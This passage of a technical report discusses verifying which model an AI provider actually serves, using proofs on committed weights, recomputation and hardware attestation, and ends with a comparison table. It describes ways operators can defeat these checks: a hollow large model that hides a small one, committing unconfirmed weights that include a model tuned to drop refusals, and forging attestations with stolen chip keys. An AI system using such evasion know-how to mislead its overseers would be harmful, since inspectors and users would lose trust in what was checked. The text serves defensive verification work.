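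### A valid proof about the wrong model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that an operator can advertise a large model, do only the work of a small one, and still produce valid proofs. The operator commits to a model of the advertised size whose extra weights have no effect. Some layers pass their input through unchanged, and in others only a small part carries any information. The small model inside gives the same answers as the full model, so the operator can run only the small one and still produce a valid proof for the large one.

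The proof is mathematically sound, but it shows only that the answer came from whatever weights the operator committed to. Gong and colleagues examined only systems in which nobody had compared those weights with an outside reference. Without that comparison, an operator could also commit to a model fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests, and every proof about that model would be valid.

A proof about committed weights therefore gives little evidence of safety unless the inspector has confirmed the commitment. If the inspector tested a hollow model, the findings would still apply to its answers, because the extra weights don't change them. Users would get a smaller model than advertised, but it would behave like the one inspected.

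To make the connection, the inspector has to compute the commitment from the files it tested, because proof systems don't use the ordinary SHA-256 hash of those files. Sable makes this easy for open models: anyone can run its conversion program on the published weights and recompute the commitment. For a closed model, the operator would have to give the inspector the random values in the commitment as well as the weights. Simplified, the value that FlashProve-Next publishes is

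$$\text{model\_id} = H(\text{salt},\; C_{\text{weights}},\; C_{\text{configuration}}).$$

A new system prompt changes this value even if the weights stay the same. The inspector can open both versions, see that $C_{\text{weights}}$ has not changed, and test only the new prompt. With FlashProve, each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches without weakening the secrecy of the weights, so the operator eventually needs a new one even if nothing has changed. The inspector would have to confirm every replacement.

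### Comparison with attestation

Proofs and recomputation check a particular answer, so they work regardless of which server produced it or whether a router sent the question elsewhere. Attestation takes far less computation, can cover every connection, and can keep the question secret from the operator. The methods also fail in different ways. An operator with a stolen chip key can forge an attestation for a cheaper model, but that model's answers still won't pass a recomputation with the inspected weights. An inspector could therefore require attestation for every answer and recompute or demand proofs for a random sample.

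| Method | Whom the checker must trust | Cost | Configuration covered | Usable with closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on text | Whoever supplies the reference answers | Many queries | Only changes that visibly affect the text | Yes, but weak against quantisation and partial substitution |
| Token probabilities | The operator, to return genuine values | A run of the reference model | Changes that shift the probabilities | Only by someone who holds the weights |
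| TOPLOC and *DiFR* | Whoever reruns the model | One pass over each checked answer | Weights, number format and full prompt; *DiFR* can also check sampling | Only through an inspector who holds the weights and sees the prompt |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever generated the parameters | About 1% | Activations at selected layers | No |
| Sable | The proof software, and whoever confirmed the commitment | 41–50 times the cost of the answer | The integer model, the whole reply and the sampling | No, because repeated proofs leak the weights |
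| FlashProve | The proof software, and whoever confirmed the commitment | 70–95 times | The integer model; one token by default, and no random sampling | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | The proof software, and whoever confirmed the commitment | About 100 times for each proved answer | Weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, with nearly half of the work allowed to deviate | Yes |
| Attestation | The chip manufacturer, the reviewers of the serving software, and whoever guards the machine | About 3% on a busy, well-run server | Whatever the measured software records and enforces | Yes, if an inspector has hashed the weights |
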